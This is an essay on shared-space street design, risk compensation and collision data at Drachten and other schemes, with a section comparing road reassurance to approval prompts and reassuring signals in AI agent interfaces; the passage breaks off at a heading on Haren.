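# Shared-space streets, deliberately induced caution and the design of AI agent interfaces

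## What shared space is and why it is compared with AI agents

Shared space is an approach to street design that removes much of what normally separates vehicles from pedestrians, such as kerbs, road markings, signs and traffic lights. Its best-known practitioner was Hans Monderman (1945–2008), a traffic engineer from Friesland in the Netherlands. He thought that without these aids, drivers would feel less sure of themselves, slow down and watch the people around them. Towns in the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, New Zealand and elsewhere have built shared-space streets, but the approach has met steady opposition, especially from organisations of blind and partially sighted people. The idea behind shared space, that people take more care when a designer gives them less reassurance, also bears on how to design software for supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on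 a user's behalf.

The junction of De Drift and De Kaden, in the shopping centre of the Frisian town of Drachten, shows fairly well what a conversion involves. Motor traffic enters it from three directions, cyclists and pedestrians from four, and up to 17,000 vehicles a day pass through. Monderman persuaded the town to remove the traffic lights and pavements and lay the whole space as a single cobbled square, where no stream of traffic has the right of way. The work dates from 1998, though *Space for People, Not for Cars*, an article about Monderman in the magazine *Works That Work*, puts it in 2001. The junction's collision record is disputed. In 2005 he showed Drachten to a New York Times reporter, walked out into the traffic and asked who had the right of way. He did not much care about the answer, and said that people there had to "negotiate for themselves, use their own brains".

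### Origins

Pedestrians and vehicles have long shared streets. Ben Hamilton-Baillie, an English architect and urban designer, was the main advocate of shared space in Britain. In his 2008 article *Shared Space*, he points to market squares, mews courts and country lanes, and argues that kerbs originally served to keep pedestrians out of the mud and had little to do with dividing up the street. On his account, strict separation is the newer idea. Its clearest statement was *Traffic in Towns*, a 1963 report by a committee under Colin Buchanan, which held that growing traffic would force planners to keep movement and social life apart. The Ministry of Transport adopted this idea enthusiastically, and British towns acquired underpasses, barriers and signals.

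Dutch designers were moving the other way by the end of that decade. Joost Váhl and his colleagues wanted children to be able to move about freely again, and began to remove standard signs, markings, kerbs and barriers from residential streets. In 1976 the Dutch government gave these streets official status as the *woonerf*, roughly a "yard for living". Hamilton-Baillie thinks enthusiasm faded because of this recognition, since an official sign and guidance on the number and spacing of traffic-calming devices made the woonerf one more category of road. He is an advocate of shared space, and this explanation suits his wider argument against regulation.

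Monderman became head of road safety for his region in 1978, when child pedestrian casualties were a national concern. He had little faith in humps and chicanes. In the village of Oudehaske he tried removing or playing down such devices, along with signs and markings, and used landscaping to make the place look more like a village. To his astonishment, traffic slowed far more than it did with conventional traffic calming. The village of Makkinga later removed all its standard signs, signals and road markings, in 1992 according to Hamilton-Baillie and in 1998 according to Works That Work. One sign remains, announcing that the village is free of traffic signs. In Drachten he also rebuilt the Laweiplein, a junction that carries about 22,000 vehicles a day, as a roundabout, so that project involved more than removing things.

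In 2004 the approach became a four-year European project called Shared Space, and Monderman led its experts until he died in January 2008. Seven partners each ran a pilot scheme, according to the summary in Living Streets Aotearoa's *Shared space*. *Hans Monderman*, by the Project for Public Spaces (PPS), an American non-profit, credits Hamilton-Baillie with the phrase "shared space". Hamilton-Baillie carried the idea to British councils and designers, and his 2008 article opens by comparing it to an ice rink to make it plausible. Skaters fall into a common direction, with beginners at the outside, without anyone directing them, though a place with a slippery floor, steel blades and no rules would sound reckless to someone who had never seen a rink. The comparison leaves out the large difference in weight between a lorry and a pedestrian, which has no equivalent among skaters.

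### Definitions

Britain took the idea further into official policy than most countries. The Department for Transport's *Shared Space* (2011), national guidance for local authorities that the government has since withdrawn, defines shared space as a street or place designed to improve pedestrian movement and comfort by making motor vehicles less dominant and "enabling all users to share the space". "Sharing" means that pedestrians are able and willing to move freely around the street, including the parts that a conventional layout would leave to vehicles, helped by sympathetic drivers. The guidance lists signs of sharing, such as people lingering in the street, pedestrians crossing where and when they like, and drivers giving way to them.

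Simon Moody, a transport planner, and Steve Melia, a lecturer in transport, objected to this in *Shared space*, a paper they submitted in 2012. They asked whether a scheme that fails to improve pedestrian movement is still a shared space. Suppose that a county rebuilds twenty junctions without kerbs or signals, and that people on foot end up moving freely in twelve of them and keeping to the walls in the other eight. A definition based on design counts all twenty as shared spaces, eight of them failures, whereas a definition based on results counts only the twelve that worked, so the success rate is always 100 per cent.

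The Department's phrase "designed to improve" might refer only to what the designer intended, in which case a failed scheme still counts as shared space. But whether a street counts would then depend on intentions that are hard to check years later and that councils often did not write down. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, a British professional body, reviewed schemes in England and found that few had an identifiable set of formal objectives. The Knowledge Exchange, a British information service, highlighted the Institution's recommendation that councils monitor future schemes against objectives set in advance.

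Elsewhere in the same guidance the Department avoided the problem. It noticed that people were calling kerbless streets "shared surfaces" when not all of them were truly shared, so it adopted the term "level surface" for any street surface with no height difference between the areas for vehicles and pedestrians. That term still applies even if every pedestrian avoids the surface. Moody and Melia similarly define shared space by its design, as streets that minimise demarcations between vehicles and pedestrians, "regardless of behavioural outcomes". This definition lets us ask whether shared space works.

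Moody and Melia have similar doubts about the scoring system of MVA, the consultants whose research informed the guidance. MVA rated ten British sites on observable features such as kerbs, crossing points and road markings. This complaint is harder to understand, because the system rates design, so an unpopular square can score as highly as a popular one. Elwick Square in Ashford, Kent, came second on MVA's scale, although most of the pedestrians they filmed there went round the edges.

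PPS's *What is Shared Space?* prefers an even looser definition from a Dutch knowledge centre. It describes a "holistic" way of planning public space that puts the interests and individual responsibility of all its users first. The definition mentions no physical feature of a street, so a well-run park would also meet it.

The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation called the term "shared space" unhelpful when it launched its review (CIHT, 2018). The review, *Creating better streets* (CIHT, 2018), replaces it with three narrower terms. One is the *pedestrian prioritised street*, where people on foot feel able to walk anywhere and drivers feel like guests, as at Leonard Circus in Hackney, London. British law gives pedestrians no formal priority on these streets, so the effect depends on low speeds and light traffic. The review cites earlier research which suggests that people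 stop treating a street as somewhere to occupy, and start treating it as a road to cross, when traffic exceeds about 100 vehicles an hour.

An *informal street* keeps a footway and a carriageway but has few or no signs, markings and signals. The usual example is Poynton in Cheshire, which carries more than 25,000 vehicles a day. Pedestrians there still have to cross a stream of traffic, often at courtesy crossings, which are marked out by paving or layout but where drivers have no legal duty to stop. An *enhanced street*, such as Walworth Road in London, has better paving and no guardrails but keeps most conventional controls. CIHT places enhanced streets at the limit of what the term "shared space" can cover.

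The informal street matters most for the comparison with software, because CIHT describes its aim as slowing vehicles by creating some uncertainty in drivers' minds. On a pedestrian prioritised street, much of the slowing comes from the number of people walking about. The junction of De Drift and De Kaden, which made shared space famous, fits neither type well. It carries 17,000 vehicles a day, or about 700 an hour averaged over day and night, which is several times the flow at which people stop occupying a street, yet the square has no pavements. This supports CIHT's view that its types are not absolute.

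### What advocates claimed for it

Monderman wanted fewer accidents, less congestion and better traffic flow. Moody and Melia, who communicated with him in 2007, report that he did not expect people to change how they travelled. In DW's *European Towns Remove Traffic Signs to Make Streets Safer* (2006), he conceded that traffic lights had made roads safer but complained that traffic no longer flowed. According to the Department for Transport, continental schemes often served to smooth traffic at major junctions, while British ones usually aimed to let pedestrians move more freely on ordinary streets.

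British advocates claimed further benefits. In 2008 Hamilton-Baillie wrote of a shift from driving to walking and cycling, better public places and improved health, alongside efficient traffic. MVA found that councils were building shared space to improve the ambience of a place, strengthen social ties and help local trade. Moody and Melia think these claims were made before there was any systematic evidence for them. Hamilton-Baillie himself wrote that the lack of a coherent body of research limited how firm his conclusions could be.

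Monderman's aims overlap somewhat with the later ones. Works That Work presents him as caring about places where people can slow down, stay and meet, and his village schemes drew attention to the school, the church and the green. But some of the added aims conflict with the original ones. If a junction without signals lets more vehicles through, driving becomes easier, and Moody and Melia expect that shared space will favour the car wherever a council builds it instead of closing a street to traffic. Official British advice nevertheless became more favourable to shared space. The *Manual for Streets* of 2007 recommended it only for streets with low traffic, but the 2010 sequel dropped that condition and suggested that shared space might sometimes be preferable to pedestrianisation.

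The Dutch towns with the first shared-space schemes also had extensive separate routes for cyclists and pedestrians, which protected them and often gave them a shorter or quicker trip than drivers had. Drachten has a cycle bridge, for instance. People there who disliked mixing with cars could presumably often go another way, and the drivers had grown up in a country where towns took cycling seriously. Moody and Melia note that the British advocates dropped the separate routes when they brought the idea over. A British town that copied only the square was trying something different from Drachten's scheme, so results from one are weak evidence about the other.

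### AI agents and reassurance

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on files, accounts, websites or other software. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or submitting a form, and feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent asked to sort out a year of invoices might read the user's mailbox, move and rename files, fill in a spreadsheet and write to suppliers about missing documents. The user may see little of this as it happens, and a mistake can affect someone who has no control over the agent, such as a supplier who receives a wrong demand for payment.

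Many agents therefore come with approval prompts, which are requests for the user to allow or refuse the agent's next action. Before sending an email, for example, the software displays the text and the recipients and waits for a click. Designers decide which actions trigger a prompt, how much detail it contains, and whether the user can approve all similar actions at once.

Reassurance is any signal, in a street or an interface, that things are safe or under control. A green light reassures a driver, and so does a kerb, because it implies that people on foot will stay behind it. In an agent's interface, reassuring signals include a green tick beside a finished step, a message that all checks have passed, a "protected" badge and a fluent summary of the work. Approval prompts can also reassure, since a user who has seen the agent ask before deleting one file may assume that it will ask before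 doing anything serious. Much of this reassurance is accurate and useful, but it does harm when it leads to complacency, where people check a system less than its error rate warrants.

Monderman made the same complaint about roads. *Traffic engineer Hans Monderman is stirring debate*, a news item from the Congress for the New Urbanism, an American planning organisation, repeats his remark that signs promise drivers that if they behave as instructed, "nothing can happen to you". A driver who believes this watches the signs and stops watching the street, and a user who trusts the tick may likewise stop reading what the agent did. The economist Tim Harford has already discussed Monderman's junctions alongside the problem of automation in general. For agents, the proposal would be to leave out reassurances such as ticks, badges and confident summaries so that the user stays alert. A designer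 can do that and still let users look up every fact about the agent's work. Hiding a passed check to keep the user nervous would be different and more questionable.

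## How removing signs and kerbs is meant to make drivers careful

When a council removes the lights and kerbs that reassure drivers, drivers no longer know who will go first, so they slow down and watch the people around them. A driver can then catch a pedestrian's eye, wave him across or notice that he means to keep walking, and the two can settle who goes first. Collisions should become rarer, and those that still happen should do less damage because the cars are moving more slowly.

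Each step is a claim about behaviour that could be wrong. *Is Shared Space a safe solution for pedestrians and cyclists?*, part of a fact sheet from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives much the same account more cautiously, saying that road users would "allegedly" pay more attention. SWOV adds that nobody has yet established scientifically whether a shared-space design is safer for pedestrians and cyclists than a traditional one.

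### Speed, attention and eye contact

Much of the benefit should come from lower speed. A car carries on at full speed while its driver reacts, and then needs more road to brake. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 7 m/s², which is a firm stop on a dry road, the stopping distance in metres from a speed of v metres per second is

v × 1 + v² / (2 × 7)

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car travels 8.3 m while the driver reacts and 5.0 m while braking, about 13 m in all. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it travels 13.9 m and then 13.8 m, about 28 m in all. If a child runs into the road 14 m ahead, a driver going 30 km/h stops just short of the child, but a driver going 50 km/h covers almost the whole distance before the brakes begin to work and hits the child at nearly full speed.

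Attention also helps, though less than lower speed does. A driver who is already watching the child and reacts in half a second stops about 4 m shorter at 30 km/h and 7 m shorter at 50 km/h. At 50 km/h she would still need about 21 m to stop, so attention alone would not let her stop in time for a child 14 m away.

Eye contact is harder to measure. An essay in The Wealth of the Commons, a collection on shared resources, describes pedestrians who make sure that drivers have seen them and signal that the street does not belong to cars alone. Its example is a dangerous country crossroads near the Dutch village of Ureterp, which residents persuaded politicians to turn into a plaza. Each day 3,000 to 4,000 motor vehicles and 750 to 1,000 cyclists pass through it. Its motor traffic is less than a quarter of De Drift's, and negotiation probably gets harder as traffic grows, because a driver can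 watch only so many people at once. Negotiating by eye contact also fails if either person cannot see.

### Risk compensation

On this account, drivers slow down because they feel less safe. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people become less careful when they feel better protected, and vice versa. James Hedlund, who reviewed the idea in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, describes people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. The idea is much older than shared space. In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin.

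Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) looked for the same effect in roofing. Participants laid shingles on a real roof with a 27-degree slope while a virtual scene made them feel 20 feet above the ground. The researchers monitored participants' actions and physiological responses under three levels of safety protection. They warn that techniques for reducing harm can give people a false sense of security and lead them to take more risks.

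John Adams, a geographer at University College London, argued that risk compensation occurs on the roads. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor's report *Adams* (1987), he told a road-transport audience that people take more care when they perceive danger, and that perhaps we should pave the roads with ice, remove all rules and drive dangerous vehicles. He also praised Neal's Yard in Covent Garden, London, where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians mingled on a specially paved surface. He said that accidents there had fallen dramatically, but the report includes no figures. Neal's Yard was more or less a shared space about two decades before the term reached British policy.

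The psychologist Gerald Wilde held a stronger view, which he called risk homeostasis. He thought people accept a target level of risk in return for the benefits of an activity, and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. He compared this to a thermostat. If he was right, safer cars and roads bring no lasting fall in accidents, because drivers go faster or pay less attention until they are back at their target. The way to reduce accidents would be to persuade people to accept less risk.

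The American economist Sam Peltzman reached a similar conclusion from fatality statistics in 1975. He estimated that the federal safety standards introduced for new cars in the late 1960s had made little net difference to deaths. In his interpretation, drivers used some of the added safety to drive faster or more aggressively, so they were better protected themselves but killed more pedestrians and other road users, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

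### How much of a safeguard people use up

Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, worked out a way to compare such claims in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of his book on traffic safety. Let ΔS_eng be the improvement in safety that engineers would expect if everyone went on behaving as before, and ΔS_act the improvement that actually happens. Then

ΔS_act = (1 + f) × ΔS_eng

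where f measures how people's behaviour changes. The offset, meaning the share of the expected benefit that people lose by becoming less careful, is f with its sign reversed. If a new guardrail should cut deaths by 10 per cent and f is −0.4, it cuts them by 6 per cent, and the offset is 40 per cent.

Drivers offset almost none of the benefit of a safeguard they do not notice, such as the reinforcing beams inside car doors. The offset is also near zero for seat belts, which drivers do notice. Evans puts f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, and suggests that fastening a belt may even remind drivers that crashes happen.

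Evans and his colleague Robert Herman found a partial offset in an experiment where people drove across the path of an oncoming car, sometimes with normal acceleration and sometimes with restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration would have given drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by pulling out into shorter gaps.

Drivers' responses to traffic signals may fully offset the signals' safety benefit. Evans cites a 1982 study by Short, Woelfl and Chang, who found that new signals changed the types of crashes at junctions but not the total number. If that holds generally, a town that removes its signals may lose less protection than people assume.

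A safeguard does harm when it leads people to take on more extra risk than it removes. In a five-year study of pedestrian crossings that Herms published in 1972, vehicles hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 people at 400 unpainted ones. After allowing for the greater number of users at painted crossings, pedestrians there were about twice as likely to be hit. Evans infers that the paint made people feel safe although drivers were taking no more care. That seems plausible, though Herms did not measure how safe anyone felt.

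Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it implies a motive. A driver with better brakes may go faster because he enjoys it, without wanting his old level of risk back.

### Objections to the strong theory

Wilde's theory requires an offset of 100 per cent every time, and most of the cases that Evans collected do not fit. Evans also points out that deaths per mile on one class of American rural road were more than nine times as high as on urban interstate motorways. He thinks converting miles to hours could not remove such a gap. Drivers who kept their risk constant would surely have evened out the difference.

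In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reject the comparison between drivers and a thermostat. A thermostat measures room temperature, but no driver can sense the national accident rate and correct for it. Wilde had argued that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, even though deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. O'Neill and Williams answer that deaths per head fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18 per cent after that.

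In Wilde, Robertson and Pless (2002), *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Leon Robertson and Barry Pless argue against Wilde's theory. They cite observations in Newfoundland, where drivers took no more risks after a seat-belt law than before it. They also argue that drivers who wanted to keep risk constant would stop wearing belts in cars with airbags, which people do not do. Their main evidence is that deaths of car occupants per distance travelled fell by nearly two thirds in the United States between 1964 and 1990, and they attribute 90 per cent of the fall to changes in vehicles. These figures do not directly refute Wilde's theory, which concerns risk per hour or per head, but they fit very badly with the idea that safer cars are pointless.

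Peltzman's estimate has also been disputed. Evans doubts it because drivers could not see most of the equipment that the standards required, so they had little to react to. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety Policy* adds that if drivers became more reckless, pedestrians should have become more careful in response. *Give PrEP a chance*, a medical paper on whether HIV-prevention drugs encourage risky behaviour, says his results have since been proven wrong. Although Peltzman's numbers and Wilde's constant have been rejected, Evans and his fellow critics accept the milder idea that people sometimes adjust their behaviour. They largely agree that drivers respond to changes that they notice and that affect driving, such as changes to brakes, headlights and handling, but respond little to things that matter only in a crash.

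This is good news for shared space, since drivers cannot miss the removal of kerbs and signals, and it directly changes the driving task. But casualties will fall only if drivers respond very strongly, taking enough extra care to prevent more casualties than the kerbs and signals did. Suppose that removing them would raise casualties by 10 per cent if everybody drove as before. If extra care offset three quarters of that increase, casualties would still rise by 2.5 per cent. If it offset all of it, as Wilde would predict, casualties would return to the old level and the town would be no safer.

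Evans found that crashes between two small cars caused 30 per cent fewer injuries and deaths than crashes between two large cars, relative to the numbers registered and after correcting for drivers' ages. A driver in a small-car crash was 2.35 times as likely to be seriously hurt or killed, but small cars had far fewer crashes. That may be partly because of who buys small cars, but he also cites studies that found drivers of larger cars went faster.

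### Tullock's spike

The economist Gordon Tullock suggested an extreme version of the principle. If the government really wanted people to drive carefully, he said, it should fit every steering wheel with a sharp spike pointing at the driver's chest. Evans similarly thinks that people would drive more carefully than they do in an average car if their car were loaded with dynamite that would go off at the smallest impact. His reason is relevant to shared space. Dying in a crash is normally a remote and abstract possibility, and dynamite makes it a real one. Frequent small penalties also influence drivers more than rare, terrible ones. In his example, a 20-dollar fine does more to control speed than the link between speed and death does.

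Few people would want the spike, even if they believed in risk compensation. If it made a collision ten times as likely to kill the driver, collisions would have to fall by more than 90 per cent to save any lives. Burst tyres, ice and other people's mistakes cause some collisions that the driver could not prevent by taking more care. Drivers may also accept a known danger if the reward is high enough. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the normal rate per mile, yet people kept entering the race.

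The spike has one advantage over shared space, which is that it threatens the person whose behaviour needs to change. A driver in a shared square still has a steel body around her. She may fear hurting someone, or the blame and trouble that would follow, but the pedestrian faces the physical danger and has no control over the car.

### Humps and self-explaining roads

Induced caution is the extra care people take when a designer makes them feel less safe or less certain. It is one way to slow traffic. Another is physical traffic calming, which makes fast driving uncomfortable or difficult. A hump jolts the car, and a narrowed carriageway leaves less room for error. A hump will slow even a driver who has no interest in what others are doing, as long as she notices it or has driven over it before.

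Self-explaining roads, an idea that Dutch researchers developed in the 1990s, slow drivers by making the road clearer, whereas De Drift slows them by making them unsure what to do. Engineers make residential streets look like one another and unlike through roads, so that drivers can recognise at a glance what kind of road they are on and what speed suits it.

The distinction is less clear in real schemes. The plaza near Ureterp helps drivers perceive that they are close to villages, though its layout leaves open who has priority. The Laweiplein has a roundabout, which forces cars to turn. When traffic slows there, we cannot tell from the speeds alone how much of the effect comes from uncertainty. Moody and Melia raise this problem with MVA's analysis of ten British sites, in which streets with fewer demarcations had lower speeds. MVA's model left out narrowing and bends, so some of the apparent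 effect of missing demarcations may have come from those features. Engineers may also have been more willing to remove demarcations where traffic was already slow.

A designer can also make a road feel more dangerous without making it more dangerous. Evans describes an experiment by Denton, who painted bars across a Scottish road at shorter and shorter intervals, so that drivers thought they were going faster than they were and slowed down. Removing a kerb makes drivers less certain, but unlike painting bars, it may also remove something that was keeping cars off pedestrians. Whether this makes the street safer depends on which effect is larger.

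### Objections to creating danger

Methorst, Gerlach and colleagues (2007), in *Shared Space: Safe or Dangerous?*, left open whether creating danger is a sound way to improve safety. They called shared space a compelling concept, said it had made public places much better and accepted that safety had improved in all of the showcase projects. They also asked whether it could work on main traffic roads and in very large cities, where traffic is more hectic and people are more anonymous.

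The most basic problem is that people may not notice the danger. Drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reading a message may not notice that the kerbs have gone, yet they are the ones who most need to slow down. Young children may not understand that a paved square is also a road. Evans similarly doubts that one model could describe both a commuter at five in the afternoon and a drunk driver at two in the morning. Even a sober, attentive driver judges danger from what she can see, which may not include a cyclist behind a van.

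People who notice a danger may still respond in the wrong way. In Israel, engineers made green lights blink for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers that the signal was about to change. Hakkert and Mahalel concluded in 1978 that crashes had increased. Some drivers seem to have decided early to carry on and then changed their minds, and the cars behind ran into them. People at a shared junction have to make quicker and subtler judgements than drivers at a blinking light, because each person has to guess what several others intend, and two people who stop for each other can then both start again at the same time.

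The remaining objection is that when everyone is less certain, pedestrians have a stronger reason to give way than drivers, because they risk their lives in a collision that might only dent the car. Methorst, Gerlach and colleagues wrote that pedestrians and cyclists bear the burden of the compromise that shared space offers. Moody and Melia conclude from several studies that shared spaces reduce risk largely by making people uneasy, and their own research in Ashford showed that this applied to pedestrians as well as drivers. Collisions could then fall partly because frightened people keep out of the way, and a council that looked only at its casualty figures would count this as a success.

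Advocates have reasonable answers to the first two objections. People also miss things on conventional streets, where a distracted driver may run a red light at 50 km/h. If shared space slows most drivers to 30, everyone has more room to recover from a mistake, as the stopping distances show. Hamilton-Baillie's 2008 article *Shared Space* quotes a summary of work by the urban designer Allan Jacobs, who concluded from field research that separating cars from pedestrians makes streets less safe. In his view, streets that allow every kind of movement work best, because drivers are more aware of pedestrians when they mix with them. An advocate could add that Methorst, Gerlach and colleagues found that safety improved in every showcase.

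They explained, however, that residents and businesses had a say in the projects, so the designers never applied the principle as strictly as its name suggests, and the compromises made up for its weak points. In *Sense and Nonsense About Shared Space* (2008), Gerlach, Methorst and colleagues again found that such schemes might generally improve safety, but they also reported conflicts that showed the approach has requirements and limits. According to Moody and Melia, some of the purer Dutch schemes later added more formal pedestrian crossings. Methorst, Gerlach and colleagues also thought that a design based on Sustainable Safety, the Dutch policy of giving each road a clear function and keeping fast traffic away from vulnerable people, would probably do better still. The advocates therefore have a fair case that their streets are safer than the old ones, but a weaker case that danger is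 the reason. Their answers do little to address the third objection, since a street can have fewer collisions and still put most of the burden on pedestrians.

### Whether the caution lasts

Drivers' uncertainty may wear off. The Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala, whose theory Evans describes, explains how this could happen without anyone deciding to take a risk. A driver approaching a bend estimates the highest speed at which she could take it and chooses a lower one that feels entirely safe. Getting round confirms that the speed was safe, so she goes slightly faster next time, which feels just as safe, and her speed creeps up over many trips. Her actual speed and the highest speed the bend allows both vary from day to day, so the chance that she goes too fast rises steeply as the margin shrinks, and she gets no warning until something goes wrong. Summala concluded that drivers need enforced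 speed limits because they cannot safely learn the right speed by trial and error. People reading approval prompts may also become less careful after many harmless experiences.

The largest case on the roads is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Many people expected it to cause many deaths. Adams said that warnings in the press and on television had produced "a national false sense of insecurity", and that accident rates fell sharply in the first two months because everybody drove so carefully.

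The worst years on Swedish roads were 1965 and 1966, with 1,313 deaths each, according to The Local's *No new record-low for road deaths in Sweden* (2017). Viewpoint Vancouver (2018), a Canadian city-planning website, reports that deaths fell by nearly 18 per cent and injuries by 11 per cent after Sweden switched to driving on the right, but it does not state the period. If the fall in deaths is from 1966 to 1967, about 1,080 people died in 1967.

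David Baldwin, an American highway official who was in Stockholm for the change, gives a more mixed account of the first two months in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. Fatal accidents were well below the average for the time of year, but total accidents were about average, which does not fit Adams's version. Injury accidents involving bicycles and mopeds, whose riders have the least protection, were more common than usual in the first few weeks.

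Baldwin also lists other changes. The government cut the urban speed limit from 50 to 40 km/h and set temporary limits on other roads. On the assumptions used earlier, the urban cut alone shortens the stopping distance from about 28 m to 20 m. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings, and the authorities announced that they would enforce the right-of-way rule much more strictly. Lower speeds would explain why fatal accidents fell while the total did not, because a crash at 40 km/h is less likely to kill than the same crash at 50. So Sweden is poor evidence that fear alone saved lives, though fear probably helped.

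It is better evidence that people who know about a danger can still respond wrongly. Before the switch, researchers filmed pedestrians and found that 70 per cent looked right before leaving the kerb and 15 per cent looked left. A report from late October found that about twice as many were now looking the wrong way first, despite one of the largest information campaigns the country had seen. According to a survey for the official commission, the average driver had slipped back into driving on the left at least once.

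The gains did not last, though accounts differ on how quickly they disappeared. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* reports that insurance claims fell by 40 per cent and took two years to return to their old level. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* gives the same 40 per cent figure, but says first that accidents were back at previous levels within six weeks and then that they were back by 1969. Some of the confusion may come from mixing different measures. Minor accidents could well have returned to their old level in weeks, as Baldwin's average total suggests, while deaths took longer. By the end of October the government had also raised the speed limits on motorways and rural roads.

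Wilde read the episode as support for his theory. He argued that Swedes overestimated the danger at first and relaxed as they learned their mistake. A rival explanation is that switching sides gave most drivers a better view when overtaking, because their cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Popular Science notes that driving such cars on the left side of the road had led to many head-on collisions. But the better view was permanent, so it cannot explain a temporary fall, unless growing traffic hid its lasting effect.

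Moody and Melia raise the same worry about shared space. The schemes were new when they wrote, even in the Netherlands, and drivers did not expect them. If such streets became normal, they warned, drivers' unease might fade, and collisions and casualties might rise. A study done a year or two after a street opens would probably miss this, as would a study of the only shared space in a town.

The Swedish case does not settle the matter, because Swedes were unsure about their own habits and became surer with practice. In a shared square, drivers are unsure what other people will do, and those people are different every day. Winter driving may be a better comparison. Evans notes that fatality rates are lower in winter, and Adams thought that drivers take care in snow and ice because they perceive the danger, though people also make fewer leisure trips then. Drivers do not seem to get used to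 ice, even though they meet it every winter, perhaps because small skids and dented bumpers keep reminding them of the danger. A square full of people might remind drivers in the same way, since anyone who goes too fast there soon has to brake for somebody. A driver who crosses an almost empty square every morning gets no such reminder, and her speed can creep up as it does on Summala's bend.

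## What the collision and speed data show

Monderman redesigned several roads in Friesland but published no results for any of them. Claims about collisions there come from police and council records that others collected later. In *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design*, Edquist and Corben (2012), at Monash University in Australia, compiled such records for eighteen streets, junctions and villages, mostly in the Netherlands and Britain. They concluded that crash rates in shared spaces are not consistently higher or lower than in comparable conventional streets. Many of the records cover only a year or two, lack a comparison site and give no count of the people who walked or cycled through. They also leave out falls and collisions between cyclists and pedestrians.

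Four of the best-known schemes had quite different results. The yearly averages below come from the counts in Edquist and Corben's review.

| Site | Years compared | Collisions a year, before and after | Collisions with injury a year, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Drift and De Kaden, Drachten | 1994–97 and 1999–2006 | 5.0 and 4.6 | 0.3 and 1.1 |
| Laweiplein, Drachten | 1995–2000 and 2004–06 | 9.5 and 1.3 | 2.2 and 0 |
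| Rijksstraatweg, Haren | 2000–02 and 2004–06 | 11.7 and 5.7 | 1.0 and 0 |
| Bremer Strasse, Bohmte | 2004–07 and January–August 2009 | 7.8 and 18.0 | 1.5 and 0 |

### De Drift and De Kaden

Drachten removed the traffic lights from this junction in 1998 but kept more rules and markings than the photographs suggest. According to Edquist and Corben, bollards mark the pedestrian areas, paving changes and tactile strips show where to cross, and drivers should yield to anyone coming from the right. One of the four arms is a cycle route carrying about 7,000 bicycles a day.

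The figures that made the junction famous appear in a caption in Works That Work. The junction had 30 collisions, four of them with injuries, in the seven years before the change, and four collisions, none with injuries, in the two years after it. The yearly rate appears to have fallen by more than half, but numbers this small vary a lot by chance.

If the true rate had stayed the same, two years would have brought 30 × 2/7, or about 8.6 collisions, and 4 × 2/7, or about 1.1 with an injury. For rare events that happen independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events when the average is m:

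P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

When the average is 8.6 collisions, the probability of four or fewer is about 7 per cent. When the average is 1.1 injury collisions in two years, a junction where nothing had changed would still have about a 32 per cent chance of going two years without one.

The 7 per cent also depends on how long the "before" period was. Quimby and Castle (2007), who surveyed Dutch schemes for the British laboratory TRL in *A review of simplified Streetscape Schemes*, also reported 30 collisions with four injuries. Edquist and Corben, however, convert that count to five a year, which implies a six-year period. At that rate, ten collisions would be expected in two years and the chance of four or fewer is about 3 per cent, so it is reasonable to think that collisions really did become less frequent.

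Collisions did not stay low. Edquist and Corben also give a yearly series, from Gerlach, Methorst and colleagues, that runs to 2006. It has four collisions in 1999 and none in 2000, matching the caption's total of four. From 2001 to 2006 there were 4, 8, 4, 8, 5 and 4 collisions, an average of 5.5 a year, compared with 5 a year in 1994–97. The main text of the Works That Work article is consistent with this series but not with its own caption. It cites research by the traffic engineer Sjoerd Nota, who found that the number of accidents at the junction did not decline.

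The series also shows why accounts of the injuries disagree. Edquist and Corben report three minor injuries in 1999–2002 and six in 2003–2006, and most of the injury crashes involved cyclists. Their yearly table includes only two of the first three, both in 2002, so the other may have happened in the first two years. Either way, there were injuries after the conversion, and the favourable account covers too short a period to include most of them.

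Injuries rose from one in four years to nine in the following eight. If the underlying rate had been constant, there would still have been about a 10 per cent chance of at least nine of those ten injuries falling in the later period. Quimby and Castle's longer baseline, with its four earlier injuries, makes the increase even less striking. These figures do not establish that the new layout increased injuries, and they give even less support to the claim that it reduced them.

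The junction had few collisions for two years and then returned to its old rate, as we would expect if drivers' caution wears off. Edquist and Corben mention a parallel at railway level crossings, where drivers and pedestrians who know a crossing well are less likely to look for trains. If the rate was constant, the chance of so few collisions falling in the first two of the eight years is about 3 per cent. I would not rely on that figure, since anyone who picks the dividing line after seeing the numbers will find patterns too easily. Nota's explanation was that the streets around the junction still had traditional rules, and the town later extended the approach to them. That could be right, but the Laweiplein was in the same town and its collisions fell sharply.

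### Haren and regression to the mean

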